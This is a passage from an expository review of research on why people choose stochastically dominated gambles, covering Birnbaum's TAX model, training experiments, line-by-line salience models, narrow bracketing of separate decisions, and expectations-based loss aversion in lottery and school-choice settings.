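Birnbaum also separated the splitting of branches from the matching of colours, which Tversky and Kahneman had changed together. In an experiment with 157 undergraduates, these percentages chose the dominated gamble:

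| | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Colours match | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Colours differ | 74.1% | 16.6% |

Matching the colours made almost no difference, while splitting the branches removed most of the violations. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation therefore fails for Birnbaum's gambles, though these, unlike theirs, included no losses.

Other displays that might have revealed the dominance did little better. With pie charts, about 65% still chose the dominated gamble. When Birnbaum listed all twenty equally likely prizes, just over 60% did, although anyone who crossed out the matching prizes would have found the better gamble without any arithmetic. Another display gave the chance of winning each amount or more, which is what the definition of stochastic dominance compares, but 83% chose the dominated gamble, against 62% in a control group. Perhaps people read the 95% beside $14 and the 90%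 beside $90 as the chances of winning exactly those amounts.

### Weights attached to branches

Birnbaum's explanation is that people evaluate the branches they see, without merging or splitting them first. In the transfer of attention exchange model, or TAX, the value of a gamble is a weighted average of its prizes. Each branch starts with a weight that depends on its probability. It then gives up part of that weight to every branch with a lower prize, much as a tax moves money from rich to poor. For a gamble with n branches, ordered from the highest prize x₁ to the lowest xₙ, the value is

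V = [w₁u(x₁) + … + wₙu(xₙ)] / [t(p₁) + … + t(pₙ)],

where

wᵢ = t(pᵢ) − (n − i)·[δ/(n + 1)]·t(pᵢ) + [δ/(n + 1)]·[t(p₁) + … + t(pᵢ₋₁)].

Here u is utility and t(pᵢ) is the starting weight of branch i. The term after the minus sign is the weight that branch i loses to the n − i branches below it, and the last term is the weight it gains from the branches above it. The number δ controls the size of the transfers. In Birnbaum's standard version, u(x) = x, t(p) = p^0.7 and δ = 1.

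In a gamble with three branches, each branch then loses a quarter of its starting weight to every branch with a lower prize. In G+, the starting weights are 0.929 for $96 and 0.123 each for $14 and $12. The $96 branch loses half its weight and keeps 0.464. The $14 branch loses a quarter of its own weight, gains 0.232 from the $96 branch and ends with 0.324. The $12 branch gains from both and ends with 0.386. Dividing these weights by their total, 1.175, gives each branch's share. The same steps work for G−.

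| | G+ | Share of weight | G− | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prize | 90% chance of $96 | 39.5% | 85% chance of $96 | 36.7% |
| Middle prize | 5% chance of $14 | 27.6% | 5% chance of $90 | 25.9% |
| Lowest prize | 5% chance of $12 | 32.8% | 10% chance of $12 | 37.3% |
| Value | 45.8 | | 63.1 | |

G− has the higher value because the middle branch, despite its 5% probability, has more than a quarter of the weight in both gambles, and it pays $90 in G− but $14 in G+. The original gamble G0 has a value of about 58.1, so splitting its low prize to make G+ lowers the value, even though one of the pieces got better. Splitting its high prize to make G− raises the value, even though one of the pieces got worse.

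In split form, G+ and G− have the same probabilities and therefore the same weights. Only the prizes differ, so the model correctly ranks G+ (53.1) above G− (51.4). It also assigns a higher value to the split version of G+ than to the merged version (53.1 against 45.8), and most people who were not indifferent preferred the split version.

Birnbaum published the prediction for G+ and G− before anyone tested it, using a closely related formula and parameters that fit earlier data. TAX also predicts an intermediate case well. In one version of the list display, Birnbaum put at most ten prizes on each line, so the long row of $96 prizes took up two lines. If each line counts as a branch, the values are 63.9 for G+ and 68.4 for G−, a gap of 4.5 instead of 17.3. The model therefore predicts fewer violations, but still a majority. In the experiment, 53% of choices were violations.

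Because TAX takes an average, it can never value a gamble above its best prize, whereas the 1979 version of prospect theory sometimes does. TAX also implies that violations are rare outside the recipe. Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch gambles and found a dominance relation in a third of them, but TAX assigned the higher value to the dominated gamble in fewer than 2 cases per 10,000. If the model is right, a violation rate of 70% is typical only of pairs designed to produce violations.

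### Teaching people to split branches

If people choose G− only because it doesn't occur to them to split the branches, a short lesson should help. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues disagreed about this, and some of them expected training to be very effective. Birnbaum had speculated that it might take a graduate-level course. In Birnbaum's earlier surveys, about 70% of people who had finished high school violated dominance, compared with about 60% of those with bachelor's degrees and 50% of those with PhDs. Among PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making, the rate was still 42%.

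Their first experiment began with 1,309 people online, of whom 1,072 remained after exclusions for duplicate addresses and unusually fast or slow answers. One group chose between G+ and G−, trained on the same pair, and then chose again. To test whether the lesson carried over, another group made its first choice and did its training with a similar pair:

- F+ had 23 tickets for £98, one for £8 and one for £4.
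- F− had 22 tickets for £98, one for £92 and two for £4.

This group then chose between G+ and G−. A third group saw only the split forms of G+ and G−. During training, people switched the display between merged and split forms at least six times, with instructions to compare the lotteries ticket by ticket.

Before training, 68% chose G− and 71% chose F−. Afterwards, 55% of the people trained on the G pair and 63% of those trained on the F pair chose G−. Across both groups, the violation rate fell by 11 percentage points but stayed far above the 18% in the group that saw only the split forms. Of the 687 trained people, 166 switched from the worse lottery to the better one, but 92 switched the other way.

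People also chose a lottery during the training, when they could see both forms, and 33% chose the dominated one. But of the 463 people who chose correctly, 240 chose G− on the next question. The split display evidently helped many of them while it was on the screen, but they did not go on to split the branches themselves.

The second experiment tested five possible explanations for why violations were so common and why training did so little to reduce them. Its 1,998 participants were randomly assigned to five groups of about 400.

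To check whether practice had caused the improvement, the researchers gave a control group a 20-second pause instead of the training. The control group's violation rate rose from 65% to 66%, while a comparable trained group's rate fell from 70% to 59%. Based on the difference between these changes, training lowered the violation rate by an estimated 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 17.9).

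A change in random error might also have distorted the comparison. Training that merely confused people would push their choices towards 50%, which would look like an improvement. So both groups answered each question again, with the positions of the lotteries reversed. Someone with a settled preference who gives two different answers must have slipped once, so the number of reversals reveals how often people slip. From that, the researchers could estimate how many people really preferred the dominated lottery:

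| | Prefer G− | Prefer F− | Slips per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 72% | 74% | 13–14% |
| Trained group | 63% | 59% | 12–16% |

Training therefore did change preferences, by roughly 10 to 15 points. But most people still preferred the worse lottery, and slips can't explain that.

A third group of 395 people said which lottery they preferred and which was more likely to give a better outcome. Before training, 305 preferred G−, and 294 of these thought it more likely to give the better outcome. This suggests that they were mistaken about the chances, rather than knowing that G+ offered better ones and choosing G− for some other reason. But some people may have taken the second question to mean which lottery was better overall, in which case their answers about G− only repeat their preference. In a filler question, one lottery beat the other on 16 of 20 tickets but had a lower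 average payoff. Only 51% identified it as more likely to give the better outcome, and this fell to 39% after training.

Some people might also have violated dominance because they saw no difference between the lotteries but had to pick one. When a fourth group could say they were indifferent, only 17 of 401 did so before training and 6 afterwards. Violations fell from 74% to 53% in this group and from 77% to 61% in the third group, which did not have this option. The fall in the fourth group was not reliably larger.

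Finally, people might have stuck to their first answer to be consistent. The fifth group trained before making any choice, and 56% of its members still chose G−, versus 59% in the comparable group that had chosen beforehand. That difference could easily be chance.

People who switched between the displays more often during training committed fewer violations afterwards. But careful people may both switch more often and choose better, so this doesn't show that longer training would work. The researchers concluded that either the training failed to teach people that the two forms were equivalent, or most of them didn't apply what they learned.

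### Comparing the lotteries line by line

TAX scores each gamble separately. *Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance as Salience Effects* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, 2015) develops the idea that people might instead compare the gambles line by line and give most weight to the line with the most striking difference. In the usual display of G+ and G−, a reader compares $96 with $96, $14 with $90, and $12 with $12. Only the middle line has different prizes, so it attracts the most attention.

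In their model, a person multiplies the probability of the most noticeable line by δ and the probabilities of the other two lines by δ², then rescales the results to add up to one. This δ, which is different from the one in TAX, lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means a stronger distortion. The person prefers G− whenever δ is below 19/21, or about 0.90. Earlier work on salience estimated an average δ of 0.7, at which G− is worth about $87.4 and G+ about $86.2.

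Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, suggest that people compare probabilities as well as prizes. Suppose that in column i of a display one lottery pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ and the other pays yᵢ with probability qᵢ. In this model a person chooses the first lottery if

Σ { φ(pᵢ, qᵢ)·(pᵢ − qᵢ)·[u(xᵢ) + u(yᵢ)]/2 + μ(xᵢ, yᵢ)·[u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)]·(pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 } > 0.

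The functions φ and μ measure how much a difference in probability or in prize stands out. If both always equal 1, the formula reduces to expected utility.

The marble lotteries C and D illustrate the formula. With u(x) = x and no salience weights, D's extra chance of winning $45 is worth 45 cents and its smaller chance of losing $15 is worth 15 cents. The green marbles favour C by 40 cents, so D is ahead by 20 cents. A simple rule that Leland and colleagues discuss weights each comparison by the difference between the two numbers divided by the sum of their absolute values. Under this rule, the comparison of 7% with 6% gets a weight of 1/13 and that of 2% with 3% gets 1/5, so D's 60-cent advantage shrinks to about 6.5 cents. Winning $30 against losing $10 gets a weight of 1, so C keeps its full 40 cents and comes out ahead. In the five-colour display, the probabilities match and every difference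 in payoff favours B, so B comes out ahead whatever the weights.

Leland and colleagues also offer the formal definition of transparency that Tversky and Kahneman's account lacked. To construct a transparent display, they set aside the branches that the lotteries share, order the rest from best to worst, and split them until each column has the same probability in both lotteries. The columns cover every outcome with a nonzero probability. They prove that every pair of lotteries has exactly one such display.

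They then tested it on 137 students, who each made 100 choices and played one of them for money. For three pairs of lotteries, 67%, 81% and 57% of the students chose the dominated one in the merged display, compared with 3%, 2% and 3% in the transparent display. The violations in the other experiments therefore can't be explained by people not caring because they were unlikely to be paid.

Leland and colleagues had subjects draw from a separate bag for each lottery, and subjects still often chose the dominated one. This rules out two other explanations, regret theory and the original salience theory of risk. In regret theory, people care about what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances, and in salience theory they also compare payoffs state by state. When the draws are independent, any prize in one lottery can coincide with any prize in the other, and both theories then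 imply that people obey dominance.

Varying the probabilities is another way to test the accounts against each other. One simple rule would be to ignore the probabilities and choose the lottery that wins on more lines. Birnbaum (2005), in *A Comparison of Five Models that Predict Violations of First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, rejected such a rule because violations rose and fell with the probabilities across seven studies with 1,802 people. In one case that Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster discuss, the dominated gamble had a 55% chance of $96, a 35% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12, and 61% still chose it over G+. TAX easily predicts this choice, with a value of 63.2 for the dominated gamble and 45.8 for G+. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's salience model predicts it only if δ is below 0.69, so someone at the estimated average of 0.7 would narrowly prefer G+.

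Splitting the branches equalizes the branch weights and lines up the prizes at the same time, so it can't distinguish TAX from line-by-line comparison. Showing one gamble at a time is more informative because it leaves nothing to compare line by line. In a pricing study that Birnbaum describes, people saw 166 gambles one by one and judged the highest price a buyer should pay for each. The median price was $30 for G+ and $60 for G−. When they judged the lowest price a seller should accept, the medians were $73.50 and $81.50. Comparison between the gambles therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it may strengthen the effect when people see both.

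TAX also doesn't explain some choices. According to Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, when two gambles have different numbers of branches, people tend to choose the one with more favourable branches, which their model explains but TAX doesn't. Leland and colleagues' model wrongly predicts that the violations of expected utility that Allais discovered should disappear in transparent displays. In three of four tests, people instead showed the opposite violation, which no theory known to Leland and colleagues predicts.

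The recipe also provides a test of prospect theory's rule of discarding dominated options. Someone might see that G+ beats G0 and that G0 beats G−, since each comparison involves only one change, yet fail to see that G+ beats G−. If they then chose G− over G+, their preferences would be circular. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that a 2016 experiment tested for circular preferences and found that at most a few people might have had them.

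## Separate decisions that are dominated in combination

A person who chooses G− over G+ has misjudged a single pair of lotteries. People can also end up with a dominated result after two choices that each look sensible and that they understand perfectly well. Most students did so in the two-decision problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) set in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*:

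- Decision 1: (A) a sure gain of $240, or (B) a 25% chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- Decision 2: (C) a sure loss of $750, or (D) a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

In the first decision 84% took the sure gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. This is the usual pattern of avoiding risk with gains and, as prospect theory's value function implies, seeking it with losses. But each student would get the results of both decisions, so what matters is the total. If the two gambles are independent, the totals are:

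| Choices | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Certain loss of $510 | −$510 |
| A and D | 25%: win $240; 75%: lose $760 | −$510 |
| B and C | 25%: win $250; 75%: lose $750 | −$500 |
| B and D | 6.25%: win $1,000; 37.5%: nothing; 56.25%: lose $1,000 | −$500 |

Choosing A and D leaves a person $10 worse off than choosing B and C, in both the good outcome and the bad one. Yet 73% of the students chose A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

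D is the same gamble as B with $1,000 subtracted from each payoff. Someone who picks A over B gives up the missing $10, on average, to avoid that gamble. By picking D over C, they take the gamble on again without raising their average payoff.

### Why most attitudes to risk lead to the same trap

The example depends on the students' mixture of caution and daring, but a person who is cautious about everything can also choose a dominated combination. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved that anyone who brackets narrowly and does not have constant absolute risk aversion will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of independent decisions.

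To define that exception, start with the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. It measures how much a person would give up, on average, to be rid of the risk. A person has constant absolute risk aversion if the risk premium of every gamble stays the same when the same amount is added to all its payoffs. For someone who maximizes expected utility and dislikes risk, this means a utility function of the form

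u(x) = −e^(−rx), with r > 0,

up to a change of scale. Adding an amount d to every payoff multiplies expected utility by e^(−rd), so the certainty equivalent rises by exactly d and the premium doesn't move. Risk-neutral people also qualify, since their premium is always zero, and so do people who seek risk to a constant degree.

Now take someone without this property, whose utility from winning x dollars is √x. A coin flip for $0 or $100 has an average utility of 5, the same as a sure $25, so its risk premium is $25. Add $300 to both payoffs, and the flip for $300 or $400 is worth as much as a sure $348.21, a premium of only $1.79. Offer this person two choices:

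- a sure $26, or a coin flip for $0 or $100;
- a sure $348, or a separate coin flip for $300 or $400.

People who decide one at a time take the sure $26 and the second coin flip, and finish with $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given them $348 or $448. They are $22 worse off either way, although they never sought risk or faced a loss.

The general proof follows the same steps. If adding a fixed amount to a gamble changes its risk premium, we can set the sure amounts so that the person buys safety in one choice and refuses it at a lower price in the other. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and more money, and we can bring the gain as close as we like to the difference between the two premiums. For people with constant absolute risk aversion, the premiums are equal, so no such gain is possible. When the gambles are independent, these people make the same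 choices separately as they would jointly.

The proof assumes only that a person can rank all lotteries, prefers more money to less and has a certainty equivalent for each lottery. So it applies to cumulative prospect theory as well as expected utility. A person who follows cumulative prospect theory never picks a dominated gamble in a single choice, but can still pick a dominated pair when making two choices separately.

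Rabin and Weizsäcker also calculated how much money people who maximize expected utility can lose by making decisions separately. For a given range of payoffs, they compared the person's utility curve with the closest curve that has constant absolute risk aversion. K is the largest horizontal gap between the two curves, measured in dollars. Within that range, there is a pair of choices, each between a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble, that makes the person lose K or an amount arbitrarily close to it. With the average preferences they estimated from a survey, K was about $183 for payoffs between −$1,550 and $2,500.

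A well-designed pair of choices could cost that much, but a typical pair may cost far less. K grows as the range widens, and it grows without limit for many common utility functions. However, Rabin and Weizsäcker think narrow bracketing becomes less plausible as the amounts get larger.

Paying some attention to the total doesn't remove the problem either. Rabin and Weizsäcker considered a person who gives some weight to the combined result and some to each result alone. Unless that person has constant absolute risk aversion, they will still choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, however little weight they give the separate results.

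### Laboratory and survey results

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the 1981 problem with 190 people, mostly students, in London. They replaced the dollar amounts with pounds and divided them by 100, so that A was a sure £2.40. They told participants about a £22 show-up fee a day in advance, partly so that losing some of it would feel like a real loss.

| Amounts | Real money? | Presentation | People | Chose A and D |
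|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Two decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Small | No | Two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| 100 times larger | No | Two decisions | 48 | 54% |
| Small | Yes | One choice among four totals | 45 | 0% |

Real payment made no reliable difference, but showing people the four totals eliminated the violations. The 28% who chose A and D is well below the 60% of 126 people who did so in Tversky and Kahneman's own version with real money. In London, fewer people took the sure gain (49%, against 67%) and fewer gambled on the loss (68%, against 86%).

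In the survey, 1,130 people from a representative panel of US households made hypothetical choices. With the original dollar amounts, 66% chose A and D when the decisions were presented separately, and 6% did so when they saw the four totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker also wrote three new pairs of decisions. In one pair, the first decision was between a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,100. The second was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. None of the possible totals is a loss, so a person who added the decisions together would not be gambling to avoid one. Even so, 67% gambled in the second decision, and half chose the dominated combination.

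Narrow bracketing can't fully explain the choices in another new pair. The dominated combination gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing, and the better one gave an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Half of the respondents chose the dominated combination when they made two decisions, and 29% still chose it when they saw the totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for that 29%. Perhaps the loss of $1,000 looked worse beside a gain of $100.

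To estimate how many people bracket narrowly, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a model with two types of people. Narrow bracketers decide one problem at a time, broad bracketers consider all the combinations, and both sometimes make errors. The model fitted best with 89% narrow bracketers, compared with 83% in an earlier version of the paper (Rabin and Weizsäcker 2007). It assumes that everyone has the same taste for risk, which is surely false, but a rougher calculation without that assumption also suggests that narrow bracketing is common. This calculation used two groups in the survey that had the same options, split into separate decisions in different ways. Broad bracketers who preferred more money to less could account for at most 33% of the choices in these groups, however much their tastes varied.

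Education made no clear difference. The violation rate was 9% lower among respondents who solved three maths problems than among the rest, and 5% higher among those with a bachelor's degree than among those without, but neither difference was statistically reliable. By contrast, Birnbaum's better-educated respondents did noticeably better when choosing between G+ and G−.

### Testing how people bracket

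The 1981 problem can show that someone failed to combine the decisions, but not that they succeeded, because any answer other than A and D is compatible with both narrow and broad bracketing, given a suitable taste for risk. The paid London experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the 72% who avoided that pair bracketed their decisions. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments whose results could rule out either kind of bracketing.

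They gave each participant five decisions, some of them in two parts, and paid for the sum of the parts. One decision in their experiment on risk was:

- Part 1: divide 10 tokens between an asset that pays $1 a token if a die shows 1 to 3 and an asset that pays $1.20 a token if it shows 4 to 6.
- Part 2: divide 16 tokens between two assets that pay on the same rolls, at $1 a token each.

The most common answer put 4 tokens on low numbers in part 1 and 8 in part 2, with the rest on high numbers. This pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. High numbers pay better in part 1, so it makes sense to bet on them there. Someone who puts all 10 tokens on high numbers in part 1, and 12 of the 16 on low numbers in part 2, gets the same $12 on a low roll but $16 on a high one. A very cautious person could have secured $14 whatever the roll, but only one of the 99 participants came close to doing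 so.

To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman repeated the same part in different decisions. A narrow bracketer should answer that part the same way each time, regardless of the other parts. A broad bracketer may change the answer, but should never choose a dominated total and should choose consistently between totals. The other two experiments applied these ideas to dividing money between two strangers and to shopping for imaginary apples and oranges, with a known formula for converting the fruit into cash.

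Between 40% and 43% of participants in each experiment were consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0% and 16% with broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman then matched each person to the model that described them best, with a penalty for models that fit almost any set of choices:

| | Risk | Sharing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| Broad | 2% | 10% | 27% |
| In between | 7% | 6% | 5% |
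| Unclassified | 13% | 9% | 1% |

On average, 74% were narrow bracketers, 13% were broad bracketers and 6% were in between. These figures are close to Rabin and Weizsäcker's, and they don't depend on assuming that everyone has the same tastes. They also suggest that a population is better described as a mixture of narrow and broad bracketers than as a group in which everyone combines their decisions a little.

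An observer who sees only one part of the sharing experiment can easily misread a broad bracketer. In one part, all the broad bracketers gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, which looks like indifference to fairness. In the other part, they had given nothing to the first and $12 to the second, so each stranger received $14 in total.

Many people seem to bracket narrowly even after looking at both parts of a decision. Ellis and Freeman reran the risk experiment online with 200 people and told some of them to examine both parts before choosing. More people looked, but only two of the 200 qualified as broad bracketers. In the versions that put the parts on separate tabs, 28 people had seen both parts of each two-part decision before making their final choices, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly.

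### Combining some decisions but not others

Between these two extremes, a person might combine salary with rental income but consider investments separately. In Ke and Zhang's model, the person adds up the certainty equivalents of these brackets. Ke and Zhang prove that any such grouping, however coarse, leads the person to violate dominance in some choice unless their preferences are the same as those of someone with a single bracket.

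People who evaluate risks in separate brackets can choose a dominated combination because risks in different brackets can offset each other. Suppose one source of income pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. Together they pay a certain $100. A risk-averse person who keeps them in separate brackets might value each at $45, and so prefer a sure $95 to the pair. Adding more sources to either bracket doesn't prevent this, because the two offsetting sources are still valued separately. Constant absolute risk aversion doesn't prevent it either, because it rules out dominated choices only when the risks are independent. Ke and Zhang show that, with independent risks, a person can have several brackets and still respect dominance, provided that the same utility function, with constant absolute risk aversion, applies in all of them.

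This result means that an economist who assumes any such grouping of income has to accept some dominated choices. It is a result about a model and doesn't show how people group their income.

### Whether combining decisions is worth the effort

Combining decisions takes effort, and the reward is often small. In the paid London experiment, choosing A and D instead of B and C cost people 10p, and it does not seem foolish to skip the arithmetic for that amount. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people can be justified in acting on the first way they see a problem, because looking for other ways takes effort. They still thought that framing and prospect theory explained the details of people's choices better than the effort of thinking did.

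If people consider decisions separately mainly to save effort, they should combine them more often when more money is at stake. None of these experiments tests this properly. The share choosing A and D rose when Rabin and Weizsäcker multiplied the amounts by 100, but the larger amounts were hypothetical, so extra care would have earned nothing. In one of Ellis and Freeman's shopping decisions, worth up to $16, narrow bracketers lost an average of $1.41 and broad bracketers $0.29. But only one decision in five counted for payment, so the narrow bracketers' expected loss was about 28 cents.

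Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are saving effort. In an online version of the shopping experiment, 16 people used a calculator to work out the payoff from a basket they could get only by combining both parts. Only three of them qualified as broad bracketers, even though they had already done some of the work. People who are good at maths also didn't do clearly better in the survey, as they should have if arithmetic were the obstacle. It seems more likely that many people never realize they could gain by combining the decisions, and so never weigh that gain against the effort.

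Small costs can also add up. Ellis and Freeman recall a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a bet but offered to take a hundred like it. Someone offered those bets one at a time might refuse them all and miss a package they wanted. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that one dominated pair among many decisions is enough to make the whole collection dominated, and that people usually face decisions further apart than two questions on a sheet of paper. They also caution that the number of dominated choices doesn't measure how much people lose, since narrow bracketing can be costly without producing a dominated result, and a dominated result may cost only pennies.

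Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider the defence that people may care about good and bad news for its own sake. Someone who will learn the results of two gambles at different times could then have a reason to treat them separately. This doesn't justify choosing A and D, because people learn both results at the same time.

Nobody can combine every decision they face. Tversky and Kahneman thought people would need help with the calculations even for a portfolio of investments. The effort involved is a good reason not to try to combine everything, and a fair reason to ignore a difference of 10p. But it doesn't justify treating two decisions on the same page separately when hundreds of pounds depend on them.

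## Reference points, loss aversion and the preference for certainty

A person who brackets narrowly could do better with a little more arithmetic, but someone who has done all of it may still have a reason to choose a dominated option. If hoping for a prize and not getting it hurts enough, a person may prefer no chance of the prize at all. People may also like certainty for its own sake and give up something to have it.

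### Expectations as the reference point

Prospect theory doesn't settle what the reference point is. Many researchers have used what the person has now. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin used what the person recently expected to get. By their definition, an employee who expected a salary of $50,000 and gets $40,000 feels a loss, even if the old salary was $30,000.

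In their model, the utility of ending up with w after expecting r is

u(w|r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

Here m(w) is the value of the money itself, and μ adds the pleasure of getting more than expected or the pain of getting less. In the simplest version, m(w) = w, and

μ(z) = ηz if z is zero or more, and μ(z) = ηλz if z is negative.

η measures how much these feelings count compared with the money itself. λ, which is greater than 1, measures how much more a shortfall hurts than an equal surplus pleases. With η = 1 and λ = 3, an unexpected $10 adds 20 to utility, half from the money and half from the pleasant surprise. Getting $10 less than expected lowers utility by 40.

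People often don't know what to expect, so they compare the result with each amount they might have received, weighting each comparison by its probability. Someone who gets $50 from a lottery that might instead have paid nothing or $100 feels some gain relative to nothing and some loss relative to $100.

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the model with a person who faces a 50% chance of paying $100 and can insure against it for $55. If the risk comes as a surprise, the person was expecting to pay nothing, so the premium feels like a loss. They will probably go without insurance, because losing $100 feels less than twice as bad as losing $50. But if they have long planned to pay the $55, the premium no longer feels like a loss. Going without insurance is now an even bet between losing $45 and gaining $55 relative to the plan. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would dislike this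 bet and buy the insurance.

Whether the person can violate dominance also depends on timing. If they choose just before the outcome, their expectations are already fixed and more money is better whatever they expected, so they never choose a dominated option. If they commit long in advance, they come to expect whatever they have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin call the best choice in this situation a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, and it can be a dominated option.

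### Why someone might refuse a free chance

Suppose someone can have a free ticket with a 50% chance of x and otherwise nothing, and the draw is some months away. Once they have accepted it, the ticket describes both what they expect and what they will get. Comparing each possible result with each possible expectation gives four cases:

| Compared with | Result | Weight | Gain or loss felt |
|---|---|---|---|
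| x | x | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | x | 1/4 | ηx |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | −ηλx |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The ticket also pays x/2 on average, so its value is

V = x/2 + ηx/4 − ηλx/4 = x/2 − η(λ−1)x/4.

A person who refuses the ticket expects nothing and gets nothing, which has a value of zero. They prefer this to the ticket whenever η(λ−1) is greater than 2, because the ticket's value is then negative. With η = 1 and λ = 3.5, for example, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 50 − 62.5 = −12.5.

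For a ticket that wins with probability p, the value is

V = px·[1 − (1−p)·η(λ−1)].

This is negative if p is below 1 − 1/[η(λ−1)]. Small chances are the easiest to refuse, since the holder will almost certainly be disappointed. If η(λ−1) is greater than 1, the person would rather have nothing than a small enough chance. Kőszegi and Rabin cite Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein's suggestion that a small chance of release could make a prisoner worse off, because it makes staying in prison harder to bear.

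The formula can also be written as V = x·w(p), where w(p) = p − η(λ−1)·p(1−p). Unlike the weighting function in cumulative prospect theory, w falls at first if η(λ−1) is greater than 1, so improving the odds from 0% to 1% makes the ticket less attractive. When w never falls, the model overlaps with cumulative prospect theory. *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* proves that, in this case, the model's preferences are exactly those that belong to both rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility, another generalization of expected utility.

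### Whether measured loss aversion is large enough

Experiments on loss aversion usually offer people bets that they weren't expecting, so the reference point is what they already have. An extra dollar is then worth 1 + η, and a lost dollar costs 1 + ηλ. The ratio that these experiments measure is therefore

L = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η),

which is smaller than λ. Rearranging gives

η(λ−1) = (L − 1)(1 + η).

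If L is at least 2, the right-hand side is greater than 1 for any positive η. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a person will therefore refuse some small chances if losses count twice as much as gains, which is the conventional estimate. For a person to refuse a 50% chance when L is 2, η must also be greater than 1, so that feelings about gains and losses count for more than the money. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, η must be greater than 0.6. Simple bets of this kind can be used to measure L but not to separate η from λ, so they can't show whether η is that large.

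The next table gives the chance of winning below which the person would refuse a free ticket:

| Measured ratio L | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never refuses | Never refuses | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 2.25 | 47% | 60% | 73% |

Many of these figures are hard to believe. Few people would turn down a free ticket with a 30% chance of $20, and millions pay for tickets with far worse odds. Kőszegi and Rabin leave out people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, which would make long shots more attractive. They also mention that people might accept more chances than the simple formula implies because the pain of missing a prize grows more and more slowly as the prize gets larger, while the value of the money keeps growing. People also may not foresee that hoping for a prize will make it more painful to miss. Even so, it isn't absurd to refuse a small chance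 of a prize in order to avoid disappointment, particularly when the wait for the result is long.

### Ranking schools and jobs

School admissions often involve such a wait. Many school and job matching systems use a procedure called deferred acceptance, in which applicants submit a ranked list and the system then works through the lists:

1. Each applicant applies to the first school on their list.
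2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to the next school on their list. Each school compares them with the applicants it is holding and again keeps the ones it ranks highest.
4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

Applicants lose nothing by listing a school first, even if they are unlikely to get in. If it rejects them, their second choice considers them on the same terms as if they had listed it first, because its earlier acceptances are only provisional. Reporting their true ranking therefore never hurts them, a property economists call strategy-proofness. Moving a favourite school down the list cannot get them a better place and may get them a worse one.

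Participants frequently submit rankings that look dominated, both in experiments and in real applications with a lot at stake, according to *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin, 2019). They worsen their prospects by passing up small chances of good outcomes. Dreyfuss and colleagues argue that this may be partly intentional, because an applicant who doesn't hope for the best school can't be disappointed by missing out on it.

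Take a student who values a selective school at 100 and a local school at 60, and who has a 10% chance at the selective school and a guaranteed place at the local one. An honest ranking amounts to a guaranteed 60 and a 10% chance of 40 more. By the formula above, that chance is worth

0.1 × 40 × [1 − 0.9·η(λ−1)].

If η(λ−1) is 2, the chance is worth −3.2, so the student will put the local school first. A 60% chance at the selective school would be worth 4.8, so the student would report the true ranking. Loss aversion therefore implies that people will avoid long shots but not schools they are likely to get into.

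Dreyfuss and colleagues tested the idea by reanalysing data from experiments on a simpler procedure, random serial dictatorship. Participants rank the options, a random draw determines their order, and each in turn gets their highest-ranked option that is still available. A model with loss aversion fitted the rankings better than one without it. The estimated amount of loss aversion was plausible, since it would explain the levels of risk aversion commonly found elsewhere.

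The rival explanation is that applicants misunderstand the rules. They may think that a school favours those who rank it first, or that ranking a long shot first will lose them their second choice. This would be true if schools gave out their places permanently in each round, as some applicants may assume. Applicants who believe this would move long shots down their lists, as loss-averse applicants would, so avoiding long shots fits both explanations. The better fit of the model with loss aversion therefore doesn't rule out misunderstanding.

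A more decisive test would remove the procedure and show people only the odds. The student above would choose between a guaranteed 60 and a lottery with a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 60. A student who had only misunderstood the rules would take the lottery, while one who wanted to avoid disappointment would still take the guaranteed 60. Explaining the procedure more clearly should also help the first student but not the second.

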